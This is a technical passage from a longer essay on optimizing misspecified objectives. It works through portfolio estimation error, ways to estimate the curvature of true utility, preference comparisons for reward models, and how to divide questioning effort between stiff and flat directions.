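Equal weights select the middle bullet. For someone whose true weight on stopping power is 0.7, that bullet has only 65% of the utility of the best one. This percentage depends on the zero point of each scale, which here is the score of the worse of the two extreme bullets on that criterion. The police and their critics disagreed about this weight, so equal weighting settled their dispute by compromise but did not show that the weight was unimportant.

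### How a harder search makes weights matter more

Suppose an optimizer divides a budget of 1 between two goods, x and y, and a plan may waste some of it. True utility is x + 2y, but the proxy is 2x + y. The optimizer draws plans at random, with every affordable plan equally likely, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

| Plans compared | Average true utility of the plan chosen by proxy | Average if true utility made the choice | Proportion obtained |
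|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 84% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.62 | 68% |
| 100 | 1.03 | 1.88 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 1.96 | 52% |

A short search mostly eliminates wasteful plans, which score low on both objectives, so true utility rises. Once the remaining plans spend nearly the whole budget, the optimizer can raise the proxy only by moving money from y to x, and each such move lowers true utility. In the limit it spends everything on x, which is the 50% loss that Cross and colleagues describe for a straight frontier. True utility is then no higher than the average for a random plan.

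Without the budget, a harder search would not have this effect. If x and y were independent and each followed a bell curve, an optimizer with the swapped weights would on average obtain 80% of the attainable improvement over a random option, however many options it compared. The flat maximum disappears when the optimizer reaches a limit that forces it to trade one good for another, and more powerful optimizers are more likely to reach such limits.

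## Which inputs to an investment objective are worth getting right?

Portfolio choice is probably the best-measured case of optimizing a misspecified objective. An investor has to forecast the return on each asset and estimate how the returns vary together. All of these inputs are partly wrong, so a fund with a small research staff has to decide which to improve first.

The standard objective, which Harry Markowitz proposed in 1952, is expected return minus a penalty on variance:

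U(w) = μᵀw − (γ/2)·wᵀCw

Here w lists the share of wealth in each asset, with the rest in cash, and μ lists the expected returns above the return on cash. C is the covariance matrix of the returns, and γ is the investor's risk aversion. With the correct μ and C, this formula is true utility, and with estimates in their place it is the proxy. The slope of U is μ − γCw, which is zero at

w* = (1/γ)·C⁻¹μ

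The curvature matrix is H = γC. If the investor's forecasts are μ + e instead of μ, then e is a slope error, and the formula ½ gᵀH⁻¹g gives

welfare loss = (1/2γ)·eᵀC⁻¹e

This result is exact for errors of any size because U is quadratic. The flat directions of U are low-variance combinations of assets. Buying one asset and selling a similar one short (borrowing it and selling it) carries very little risk, so the variance penalty hardly limits the size of that position.

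### Two nearly identical assets

*1/N* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2006) gives an example with two assets. Each has an expected return of 8% and a volatility (the standard deviation of the annual return) of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. Suppose γ is 2 and the 8% is measured above cash. The best portfolio then has about half in each asset, and the investor values it as highly as a riskless gain of 4.02% a year.

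| Error in the forecasts | Share in first asset | Share in second asset | Loss (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both 1 point too high | 57% | 57% | 0.06 |
| First 1 point too high | 678% | −572% | 3.14 |
| First 1 point too high, second 1 point too low | 1,300% | −1,200% | 12.5 |

The eigenvalue of C is 0.04 × 1.99 = 0.0796 when the investor holds more of both assets and 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004 when the investor buys one and sells the other. The same error is therefore 199 times as expensive in the long-short direction. In the third row, one forecast of 9% instead of 8% destroys more than three quarters of the portfolio's value. (DeMiguel and colleagues rescale the two positions to add up to 100%, which makes them 635% and −535%.)

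The factor of 199 compares errors of equal size, but the errors in averages of past returns differ in size. After ten years of data, the average return on either asset has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of only 0.9 points, because the assets rise and fall together. In general, the covariance of the slope errors after M periods is Γ = C/M, and the formula ½ tr(H⁻¹Γ) gives an expected loss of N/(2γM) for N assets, with every direction contributing equally. For these two assets the total is 5 points a year, more than the best portfolio is worth, so an investor who relied on ten years of averages would on average do worse than one who held only cash.

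If short selling and borrowing are banned, an investor whose first forecast is 1 point too high puts everything into the first asset and loses 0.02 points instead of 3.14. Best and Grauer (1991) found the same pattern in larger portfolios. With no short selling, a surprisingly small increase in one asset's expected return drove half the securities out of the portfolio, but the portfolio's return hardly changed. When the budget was the only constraint, the portfolio's expected return and variance could also be extremely sensitive to such a change.

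The book chapter *Error Maximization* calls it a fallacy that optimized portfolios are hypersensitive to input errors, because confusing similar assets does little harm. This is correct for a misallocation of a given size, but without limits on short selling, similar assets are the ones for which a small forecasting error leads to an enormous misallocation.

### Means, variances and covariances

In *The Effect of Errors in Means, Variances, and Covariances* (1993), Vijay Chopra and William Ziemba asked where analysts should spend their effort. They chose ten stocks at random from the Dow Jones Industrial Average and treated the statistics of their monthly returns from 1980 to 1989 as the true values. They then multiplied the means, variances or covariances by random factors with a standard deviation of 5% to 20%, and found the best portfolio without short selling for the altered inputs. They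 measured the loss in cash equivalents, the riskless amounts an investor would value as highly as each portfolio.

Errors in means did more than ten times as much harm as errors in variances, and more than twenty times as much as errors in covariances. The second figure is still a standard citation, for example in *Portfolio Optimization with Estimation Errors* (2024). But the ranking depends heavily on risk aversion, as Bengtsson (2003), in *The Impact of Estimation Error on Portfolio Selection*, found by rerunning the experiment on the same data. With errors of 10%, the average losses were:

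| Risk aversion | Errors in means | Errors in variances | Errors in covariances | Means compared with variances | Means compared with covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.67 | 2.56% | 0.12% | 0.04% | 22 times | 63 times |
| 4 | 2.64% | 0.23% | 0.11% | 12 times | 24 times |
| 8 | 2.64% | 0.86% | 0.52% | 3 times | 5 times |

The well-known figures match the middle row. That row is a reasonable choice because Chopra and Ziemba put most institutional investors at a risk aversion of about 3 to 5, but the ratios vary with risk aversion.

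If the investor uses C + D instead of the true covariance matrix C, the slope error at the true optimum w* is −γDw*, which grows with both risk aversion γ and the size of the positions. An error in means, by contrast, produces the same slope error whatever γ is. If the investor must stay fully invested, the positions cannot shrink much as γ rises. The loss from errors in means then falls roughly in proportion to 1/γ, while the loss from errors in C rises roughly in proportion to γ, so the ratio of the second loss to the first grows roughly as γ².

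*A note on effect of errors in input parameters* (Dupačová and Petráš, 2015) extended the experiment to much more cautious investors, and its results fit this rule. When risk aversion was already high, doubling it cut the ratio of the two losses to about a quarter of its previous value. Errors in variances and covariances became the more damaging kind once risk aversion reached about 20 on the scale used here. Few investors are that cautious, so this reversal alone would not change the advice to most funds.

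One of Bengtsson's two other doubts is about the size of the losses. Bengtsson could reproduce the original percentages only by leaving the investor's initial wealth out of the cash equivalent, so they are percentages of a month's risk-adjusted return. As a share of wealth, the 2.64% loss in the middle row is 0.04% a month. All the losses shrink by a similar factor, so their ranking stays the same.

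The other doubt is about giving every input the same percentage error. Bengtsson estimated how large the errors would be for thirty Dow Jones companies with ten years of monthly data. The typical error was 61% for a mean, 7% for a variance and 14% for a covariance. Bengtsson then simulated errors of those sizes, with and without short selling of up to 10% of wealth in each stock. The losses are percentages of wealth over one month.

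| Risk aversion | Means, no short selling | Covariance matrix, no short selling | Means, some short selling | Covariance matrix, some short selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 1.28 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 25 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 3.97 |

Without short selling, realistic error sizes strengthen the case for working on means: at a risk aversion of 5, they do 18 times as much damage as errors in the whole covariance matrix. With some short selling, the factor is only 1.6, and at a risk aversion of 10 the order reverses. Short selling allows larger positions, which magnify errors in C, and it lets the optimizer build hedges that look safe only because of those errors. (The limits on short selling act as a regularizer.)

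The answer also depends on what the investor wants from the inputs. In *The effects of errors in means, variances, and correlations*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2022) used the inputs to rank all possible portfolios by return relative to risk, instead of looking only at the portfolio that the optimizer picks. Errors in correlations usually did the most damage to that ranking. *The Relative Impact of Errors in Means and Covariances* concludes that analysts who have to choose between improving returns and covariances should definitely work on returns when the assets are shares, but that when forecasting skill is low, covariances matter much more than people had believed.

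### The optimized model is too optimistic

Errors in C also distort the investor's view of the risk. Shepard points out that the model's estimate of utility omits the second-order loss, ½ δᵀHδ. In finance, the estimate for the chosen portfolio is usually even further off, exceeding the highest utility an investor with perfect information could achieve.

Shepard takes the return forecasts as given and estimates C from T observations of N assets. Each entry of the estimate may be right on average, but the optimizer puts too much money into assets whose risk the estimate understates and too little into those whose risk it overstates. If returns follow a bell curve, the true variance of the optimized portfolio is on average about

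(1 − N/T)⁻²

times the forecast variance. Shepard's formulas also imply that, for a given expected return, the forecast variance is about 1 − N/T times the lowest attainable variance, and the true variance is about 1/(1 − N/T) times it. If the lowest attainable risk is a standard deviation of 10%, the results are:

| Assets divided by observations (N/T) | Forecast risk | True risk | True risk divided by forecast |
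|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10.5% | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 8.7% | 11.5% | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.1% | 14.1% | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4.5% | 22.4% | 5 |

The third row describes a portfolio of 500 stocks with four years of daily returns. Correcting the risk forecast requires only N and T, which every investor knows. The correction makes the forecast accurate but does not improve the portfolio, whose risk is still 14.1% when 10% was possible.

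Shepard tested the correction on about 1,800 large US stocks, using daily returns for the ten years to April 2009. The test compared optimized portfolios of 10 to 100 randomly chosen stocks with random portfolios of the same stocks. Shepard divided each day's return by the forecast risk, which gives results with a standard deviation of 1 if the forecasts are right. For the optimized portfolios, the standard deviation was well above 1 in every case. After the correction, the forecasts were nearly as accurate as those for the random portfolios, so optimization had caused the error.

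Most large funds estimate the risk of a few dozen common factors, such as industries and countries, instead of every pair of stocks. N in the formula is then the number of factors. With 50 factors and 200 observations, the correction raises the forecast risk by about a third. In a test with 500 optimized portfolios and a global model of about 8,000 stocks, the uncorrected forecasts were still only about half the true risk.

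The correction doesn't cover a risk that the model leaves out. Suppose the risk model defines cheap stocks by their book value and the return forecasts define them by their earnings. The optimizer can then bet on the difference between the two definitions, which appears to have almost no common risk. The proxy is flat in that direction but true utility is not, so a small forecast error can lead to a large and harmful position. Shepard's remedy is to add the missing factor to the risk model.

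### Comparing optimized portfolios with an equal split

If errors in the inputs do this much damage, an investor might do better to ignore the inputs and put the same amount into every asset. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested this in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009). They compared the equal split with fourteen optimizing models, most of which include some protection against estimation error, on seven sets of monthly returns. Each month they estimated the inputs from the previous ten years and recorded each portfolio's return in the following month.

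None of the fourteen models was consistently better than the equal split, whether they measured return relative to risk, the cash-equivalent return or the amount of trading. The 2006 draft reports monthly Sharpe ratios (average return above cash, divided by its standard deviation) for the plain Markowitz portfolio:

| Assets | Best portfolio in hindsight | Equal split | Markowitz portfolio from past data |
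|---|---|---|---|
| US industry sectors | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| National stock indexes | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.07 |
| US stocks grouped by size and book value, with four factors | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

The equal split captured half or less of what was possible in the first and third rows, but the Markowitz portfolios still did worse. An investor who ignored the return forecasts and minimized variance generally did better than one who used them.

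We can calculate how much data the optimizer would need. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the best portfolio and s that of the equal split. An investor who splits the money equally, and holds the best amount of cash alongside, loses (S² − s²)/(2γ). An investor who uses average past returns as forecasts loses N/(2γM). The second loss is smaller only if

M > N/(S² − s²)

DeMiguel and colleagues use S = 0.15 and s = 0.12 for US shares. With 25 assets, the optimizer then needs about 3,090 months (257 years) of data, and with 50 assets, twice as much. Errors in the covariances lengthen that period only slightly. In practice, investors estimate these models from five or ten years of data.

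The small gap between the Sharpe ratios of the best portfolio and the equal split matters as much here as the estimation errors. In one simulation with 50 assets, DeMiguel and colleagues assumed that each asset's expected return was exactly what its market exposure justified. The equal split then had a Sharpe ratio of 0.1466, compared with 0.1477 for the best portfolio, and the optimizer would have needed 158,043 months of data to overtake it. *Mean-Variance versus Naïve Diversification* proves that an equal split approaches the best portfolio when assets are not mispriced relative to their market exposure, and argues that optimizers can beat it when they are.

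Optimization looks better in Bengtsson's simulation. At a risk aversion of 5 and without short selling, an equal split lost 0.58% a month, while optimizing with realistic errors in means lost 0.38%. But Bengtsson treated average returns from one decade as the true expected returns, including Coca-Cola's 2.15% a month. Chance makes such averages vary more from stock to stock than true expected returns do, so the simulation exaggerates the loss from an equal split.

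The result has held up fairly well on newer data. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison with returns up to 2023. More strategies than in the original beat the equal split on some data sets, but none did so on every data set and measure.

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the poor results of optimized portfolios to the forecasts instead of the optimizer. It points out that averages over short rolling samples often imply implausible expected returns. With forecasts from longer samples, its optimized portfolios usually beat the equal split. This is compatible with the calculation above, which assumes that the investor has nothing better than past averages. The loss depends on the square of the forecast error, so an investor with 25 US assets would need forecasts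 about five times as accurate as ten-year averages to match the equal split.

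## How can the costly directions be found before the damage is done?

Every formula for the welfare loss contains H, the curvature matrix of true utility. Anyone who knew true utility well enough to calculate H could use true utility as the objective, so estimating H is circular in the same way as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method for updating a proxy.

H also contains far more numbers than the best outcome, x*. With d choices, x* has d coordinates, while H has d(d + 1)/2 separate entries. For 100 choices, that is 100 coordinates and 5,050 entries.

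People can often judge an outcome that they could not have specified. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give this as one reason developers train language models on human judgements of their outputs instead of on formal rules. Judgements of several neighbouring outcomes contain some information about curvature, even if nobody can state the function behind them.

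### How much of the curvature matrix is needed?

If target errors are about equally large in every direction, only the largest eigenvalues matter much. For example, if each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, the three largest account for 99.9% of the expected loss. A designer can describe those three and their eigenvectors with 297 numbers, instead of the 5,050 needed for the full symmetric 100-by-100 matrix.

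For slope errors, the directions to look for are those in which the proxy is flat. The matrix K, which determines how far the outcome moves, is a property of the proxy. Since the designer has the proxy, a computer can list the proxy's flattest directions without any human judgement. The designer then only has to ask people how much they would mind a large move in each of those directions.

For linear problems, where the best plan is at a corner of the feasible region, *What Data Enables Optimal Decisions?* (Bennouna, Bennouna and colleagues, 2025) proves which measurements of the unknown costs are enough to identify the best plan. The measurements have to cover the differences between all the plans that could still be best. Suppose a haulier has 100 possible routes but knows that only three of them could be the cheapest. The haulier then needs only two numbers, the differences in cost between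 one of the three and each of the other two. The result also holds for slightly noisy measurements, but it depends on the haulier being right about the other 97 routes.

### Asking people about trade-offs

The most direct way to measure curvature is to ask somebody to value three outcomes: a starting point, a step of size s in some direction, and an equal step the opposite way. Money can serve as the scale, for example the monthly payment that would make up for an office two degrees warmer. If λ is the curvature in that direction, the value of the starting point exceeds the average value of the two steps by about

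½λs²

Any slope cancels because it adds as much to the result of one step as it subtracts from the other. The starting point therefore doesn't have to be exactly the best outcome.

To find how two settings interact, the designer also has to ask about changing both at once. In the office with a thermostat and a fan dial, one degree too warm and one notch too fast each produce a loss of 2.5 on their own, but together they produce a loss of only 1. That is 4 less than the sum of the separate losses, so the off-diagonal entry of H is −4. Filling in the whole matrix for 100 settings would take 5,050 such valuations, even if x* were known.

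Stiff directions are the easiest to measure. Suppose each estimate of the fall in value has a random error with standard deviation 0.05.

| Curvature | Fall in value for a step of 0.1 | Estimates to average before the error is as small as the fall | Step needed for a fall of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Flat directions need large steps, because small ones could require asking someone the same question a million times. But a large step may leave the range in which utility is roughly quadratic. On the thermal comfort scale, for example, a step of 3 gives a curvature estimate of 20.9, when the true value is 41.4.

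### People adjust too little for the range

Averaging removes random errors but not the systematic ones people make when they weigh attributes against each other. The evidence for these comes from multi-criteria decision analysis, in which an analyst scores each option on several attributes and adds up the weighted scores. On each attribute, the worst available option usually scores 0 and the best scores 10. An attribute's weight therefore measures the value of going from the worst option to the best on that attribute, and it should change when that range changes.

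*Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) gives an example in which a new option widens the gap between the lowest and highest cost from €100,000 to €500,000. The weight on cost should then rise, but in experiments people often raise such weights too little or not at all.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects eight studies of this behaviour. Three of them reported a range-sensitivity index, which is 0 when people do not adjust their weights and 1 when they adjust them fully. The index ran from 0.07 to 0.78, and both of the averages given were 0.34. Only one of the other five studies found fairly high sensitivity. In a 1995 experiment by Fischer, the form of the question made a large difference. The index was 0.12 when people stated the importance of each attribute directly, 0.62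 when they compared swings from worst to best, and 0.63 to 0.78 when they made explicit trade-offs.

Monat shows what can go wrong with a buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on the shortlist cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The cheapest, a Cavalier, is the worst or joint worst on everything except price. Monat's weights give these total scores:

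| Range-sensitivity index | Weight on price | Accord ($16,100) | Saturn ($16,000) | Cavalier ($15,900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 0.62 | 0.51 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

Even with the sensitivity that Fischer measured for swing questions, the buyer chooses the worst car to save $200. Monat built the example to produce this result by giving a heavy weight to an attribute that hardly varies. Monat also acknowledges that weak adjustment often doesn't change the decision.

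The same habit would distort an estimate of curvature more. If people reported the same loss whatever the step size s, the estimate would be proportional to 1/s², so a step ten times as large would make a direction look 100 times flatter. The ranking of directions would then reflect the questioner's choice of step sizes.

Monat recommends setting the ends of each scale from the buyer's wider experience, such as $4,000 and $6,000 for a large television, so that the range doesn't depend on the shortlist. Marttunen and colleagues report that showing people the ranges and teaching them about the bias both reduce it. They also describe a splitting bias, in which an objective tends to receive more weight in total if the analyst divides it into two. In some experiments this happened even though the researchers had told people to avoid it. Most of this research used students and hypothetical decisions,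 so it is less certain how large these biases are among people with something at stake.

### Averaging slopes over many points

Engineers face a similar problem with simulations that have hundreds of inputs. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) describes how to find the active subspace, the set of directions in which the output varies most on average. For example, exp(0.7x + 0.3y) depends only on the combination 0.7x + 0.3y, so it stays constant when x rises by 0.3 and y falls by 0.7. Changing one input at a time shows that x matters more than y, but doesn't reveal this direction of no change.

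Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*, set out the procedure:

1. Draw N points at random from the region of interest.
2. Calculate the gradient ∇f at each point.
3. Multiply each gradient by its own transpose, which gives a matrix of products of slopes, and average the N matrices.
4. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector.
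5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with random resamples of the same gradients, to see how much the results vary.

If the function is true utility near x*, the gradient after a miss of δ is −Hδ. When the sampled misses average zero and have covariance Σ, the averaged matrix is HΣH. If the misses are also uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction, this matrix has the same eigenvectors as H, and its eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of H's eigenvalues. Curvatures of 100, 1 and 0.01 become 10,000, 1 and 0.0001, up to a constant factor, so stiff directions stand out more and flat ones are harder to tell apart. Averaging over a region also avoids relying on the curvature at a single point.

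Constantine and colleagues simulated a diffusion problem with 100 inputs that describe how a material varies from place to place. In the version with the finest variation, the mean squared slope in the second direction was about 1/33,000 of that in the first. The first direction mixed many inputs, so predictions were much less accurate when they used only the one or two inputs with the steepest slopes at a single point.

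Constantine and Gleich suggest setting N to between 2 and 10 times k·ln(m), where m is the number of inputs and k is the number of eigenvalues to examine. With 100 inputs and six eigenvalues, that is between 55 and 276 gradients. A computer can often obtain a gradient with about twice the computation of running the simulation. A person would have to make 100 separate trade-offs for each gradient, so even 55 gradients would take 5,500 answers, more than the number of distinct entries in H. Active subspaces are therefore practical for a function that a computer can differentiate, such as a reward model, but the result describes the proxy. We can learn about H from a simulation only if people already agree on how much its output matters.

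The accuracy also depends on the gap between successive eigenvalues. In Constantine and Gleich's bound, the error in the estimated subspace is inversely proportional to that gap, measured as a fraction of the largest eigenvalue. If each eigenvalue is a tenth of the one before, the gap after the first is 0.9 and the gap after the third is 0.009. Guaranteeing the same accuracy for three directions as for one can then take up to 10,000 times as many gradients. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, a 2015 paper, adds that some functions have no active subspace.

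### What can comparisons reveal?

People who train reward models seldom ask for valuations. They show an annotator two responses and ask which is better. The usual statistical model of these choices, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that the probability of choosing the first response is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the Fisher information matrix measures how precisely a set of comparisons determines the weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give it as the sum, over all comparisons, of

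p(1 − p)·zzᵀ

where z is the difference between the features of the two responses. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when annotators split evenly and about 0.01 when 99% of them agree, so an obvious choice yields little information. Inattention reduces the information further. In the model of *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), an annotator whose attention is halved supplies a quarter of the information about a near-even pair.

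Suppose that in 100 comparisons, one response is always one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other, and annotators split evenly. The matrix has an eigenvalue of 50 for the sum of the two weights and 0 for their difference. A designer can infer from these comparisons that the value of accuracy roughly cancels the dislike of length, but not whether people care enormously about both or hardly at all about either, which the designer would need to know to judge the stakes.

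Shen and colleagues choose new pairs by D-optimality, which maximises the determinant of the information matrix. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so this rule favours pairs that fill gaps like the one above. They compared eight strategies on two data sets and three language models, and D-optimality applied to a reward model's final layer was among the best and most stable. But the rule does not measure effects on welfare. The inverse of the information matrix approximates the covariance of the errors in the weights. When these are slope errors, as an investor's errors in forecasting returns are, that inverse can replace Γ in the expected loss, ½ tr(H⁻¹Γ). The designer therefore still needs H to know which gaps are worth filling.

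For linear problems, *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to take the decision into account when choosing which data to collect. If one model predicts costs of 1 and 2 for two options and another predicts 10 and 20, their predictions differ widely but lead to the same choice. The method therefore rescales every list of predicted costs to the same length before measuring differences, and collects data where the rescaled lists differ most. In tests on diagnosing heart disease and assigning tasks to language models, it reached the same quality of decision with substantially less data. It ignores only errors in overall scale, so it may still collect data to correct other errors that do not affect the decision.

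Comparisons have a deeper limitation when people differ in how strongly they feel. Suppose a quarter of the population prefer response A by 4 units of reward and the rest prefer B by two thirds of a unit. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts an even split, just as it would if everyone were indifferent, even though A is better by half a unit on average. Halpern and colleagues describe the general result that, unless choice probabilities are linear in the difference in reward, populations with identical comparisons can differ in average welfare. Under some assumptions about how preferences vary, however, two comparisons from each person reveal the distribution of preferences. The time a person takes to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

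Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a linear reward model can misrank two responses even when every annotator agrees on which is better. This can happen when the comparisons are badly distributed, because the fit gives priority to directions with many comparisons or large differences in features, and it can get the order wrong for a pair that differs in some other direction.

### Principal components of preference data

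In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to identify what people value from 550,000 comparisons between pairs of responses. For each pair, they subtracted a language model's internal representation of the rejected response from that of the preferred one. They then found the principal components of these differences, which are the perpendicular directions in which the differences vary most, and used each direction as a separate reward model.

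The first component alone chose the better response in 73.5% of cases on a standard benchmark, compared with 73.3% for a reward model trained in the usual way on the same small language model. Other components were good at judging particular qualities, such as humour, where one scored 96% and the ordinary reward model scored 69%. Luo and colleagues picked the best of 100 components for each quality on the test data itself, which inflates the results. With 80 test pairs, the best of 100 models guessing at random would score about 64%. Luck could therefore explain some of the smaller advantages, but not the 96%.

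A large eigenvalue for one of these components means that preferred and rejected responses often differ a lot in that direction, but it doesn't imply that welfare is steep there. Apart from centring and the factor p(1 − p), principal component analysis uses the same matrix as the Fisher information, so it mostly finds the directions about which the data are informative.

For example, suppose a medical chatbot's responses have a variance of 9 in humour and 0.01 in the accuracy of drug doses. If welfare has a curvature of 0.1 for humour and 1,000 for doses, the expected losses are 0.45 from humour and 5 from doses. Principal component analysis would rank humour first because its variance is 900 times larger, even though doses account for over 90% of the expected loss. This method is especially likely to miss serious mistakes that are rare in the data.

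### Learning the loss from simulated mistakes

Anyone who can score decisions can simulate errors and measure how much worse they make the decisions. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* for systems that predict some quantities and pass them to an optimizer. Such a system usually learns to minimize the mean squared error of its predictions, which treats all errors of a given size as equally bad.

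Shah and colleagues start from examples whose true values y are known. They add random errors to y, let the optimizer decide on the basis of the altered values ŷ, and score each decision with the true ones. They then fit the extra loss with the function

(ŷ − y)ᵀQ(ŷ − y)

and train the prediction model to minimize it. (They call the matrix H, but it measures curvature with respect to predictions. If the predictions are slopes of a smooth, unconstrained objective, Q is half of H⁻¹.) A more flexible version allows overestimates and underestimates to have different costs. The results below use a scale on which random predictions score 0 and perfect predictions score 1.

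| What the prediction model minimizes | Choosing the best of 50 resources | Choosing websites for advertising | Choosing a share portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | −0.95 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Decision loss, by an earlier method | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Learned loss with a separate weight for each prediction | −0.93 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Learned loss with the full matrix Q | −0.75 | 0.93 | 0.27 |
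| Learned loss with different costs for over- and underestimates | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

In the advertising task, errors in the predicted click rates of different users tend to add up, so the off-diagonal entries of Q matter, and a separate weight for each prediction recovers little of the gain. In the first task, overestimating the best resource is harmless, but underestimating it can change the choice. A symmetric quadratic loss can't represent that difference, and it performed worse than random predictions. The portfolio task gained almost nothing from any learned loss.

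Shah and colleagues also checked how well each learned loss matched the real one. A closer match was associated with better decisions when it was measured on the errors the trained model actually made, but not when it was measured on the random errors. The simulated errors therefore need to resemble the real ones in size and direction, which again requires an estimate of Σ.

Newer methods aim to do this more reliably and with less computation. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes efficient global losses, which learn a rule for setting the loss from each example's features, so that examples can share information. In *Scalable Decision Focused Learning via Online Trainable Surrogates*, Signorelli and Lombardi (2025) object that the losses learned by Shah and colleagues have a fixed shape and can trap training at a false optimum. They instead use a flexible statistical model that estimates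 its own uncertainty. When the uncertainty is high, the program runs the optimizer and adds the result to the model's data. This method needed fewer optimizer runs and produced decisions about as good as those of other leading methods.

Signorelli and Lombardi also let the optimizer use a simplified cost function while a different function scores its decisions, which is close to the relation between V and U. Their method can therefore measure the harm from simplifying an objective that is too complicated to optimize directly. It cannot do this for an objective that nobody can calculate, because a program has to compute the true score for each simulated decision. Having people score the decisions instead could require too many judgements to be practical, since Shah and colleagues used 5,000 samples for each learned loss in their timing tests.

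### Attributes that nobody asks about

All of these methods begin with a list of things that can vary. A survey covers the attributes that its designer thought of, a gradient has one entry for each input, and a comparison teaches a reward model only about features that it represents. If an attribute is missing from the list, H lacks a row and a column, and no analysis of the remaining entries can show that they are missing. (An omitted attribute can be the most dangerous kind, because the optimizer may sacrifice it completely.)

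Showing people whole outcomes instead of descriptions gives them some chance of noticing what the designer forgot. For example, somebody who spends an afternoon in a room can object to stale air that the description "24 °C, fan speed 3" leaves out. The trial has to include the settings the optimizer would eventually choose, and last long enough for the harm to appear.

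## How should limited specification effort be divided?

A designer who knows which directions are costly still has to decide how many questions to ask about each. Suppose every answer about direction i has a random error with standard deviation σᵢ, and the designer averages nᵢ answers. The average has an error variance of σᵢ²/nᵢ, so the formula ½ tr(HΣ) gives an expected loss from target errors of

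½(λ₁σ₁²/n₁ + λ₂σ₂²/n₂ + …)

### The square-root rule

One more question about direction i reduces this loss by about λᵢσᵢ²/(2nᵢ²). If this reduction is larger in some directions than in others, the designer can lower the loss by moving questions to those directions. The best division therefore makes the reduction equal in every direction, which happens when nᵢ is proportional to σᵢ√λᵢ. Survey statisticians use the same rule, called Neyman allocation, to divide interviews among the groups in a population.

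Take eigenvalues of 100, 1 and 0.01 again, with σ = 1 in each direction and 111 questions to ask.

| Division of the questions | Stiff | Middle | Flat | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 37 | 37 | 37 | 1.365 |
| In proportion to curvature | 109.9 | 1.1 | 0.01 | 1.365 |
| In proportion to the square root of curvature | 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.555 |

Dividing the questions in proportion to curvature is no better than dividing them equally. It assigns so few questions to the middle and flat directions that each contributes as much to the loss as the stiff one. Both divisions give the same loss for any eigenvalues if σ is equal in every direction.

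Compared with an equal split, the best division can reduce the expected loss by at most a factor of d, the number of directions. With N questions, an equal split has an expected loss of d/(2N) times the sum of the squares of the σᵢ√λᵢ, while the best division has a loss of 1/(2N) times the square of their sum. The square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares, so the ratio of the losses is at most d. In the example, which has three directions, the ratio is 2.46. With 100 directions, each with a tenth of the curvature of the one before, it would be about 52.

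The designer needs only rough values for the curvatures. If every estimate is within a factor of 2 of the truth, the loss is at most 12.5% above the minimum, and if every estimate is within a factor of 4, it is at most 56% above.

A designer usually starts with some idea of the answer. If that first guess is as accurate as one answer in each direction, the designer in the example should ask the first 13 questions about the stiff direction, and should first ask about the flat direction only after 153 other questions.

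The best division of effort depends on the size of the errors as well as the curvature. In the room with a target temperature and humidity, if the typical error is half a degree for temperature and ten percentage points for humidity, σ√λ is 1 for temperature and 2 for humidity. The designer should therefore ask twice as many questions about humidity.

### Target errors and slope errors need opposite divisions

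If the questions are about weights or prices, the mistakes are slope errors. A slope error of g causes a loss of g²/(2λ), so 1/λ replaces λ. The best nᵢ is then proportional to σᵢ/√λᵢ, where σᵢ now measures the error in a slope, and most of the questions should be about the flat direction.

| Questions about the stiff, middle and flat directions | Loss if the mistakes are target errors | Loss if they are slope errors |
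|---|---|---|
| 100, 10, 1 | 0.555 | 50.05 |
| 37, 37, 37 | 1.365 | 1.365 |
| 52, 7, 52 | 1.033 | 1.033 |
| 1, 10, 100 | 50.05 | 0.555 |

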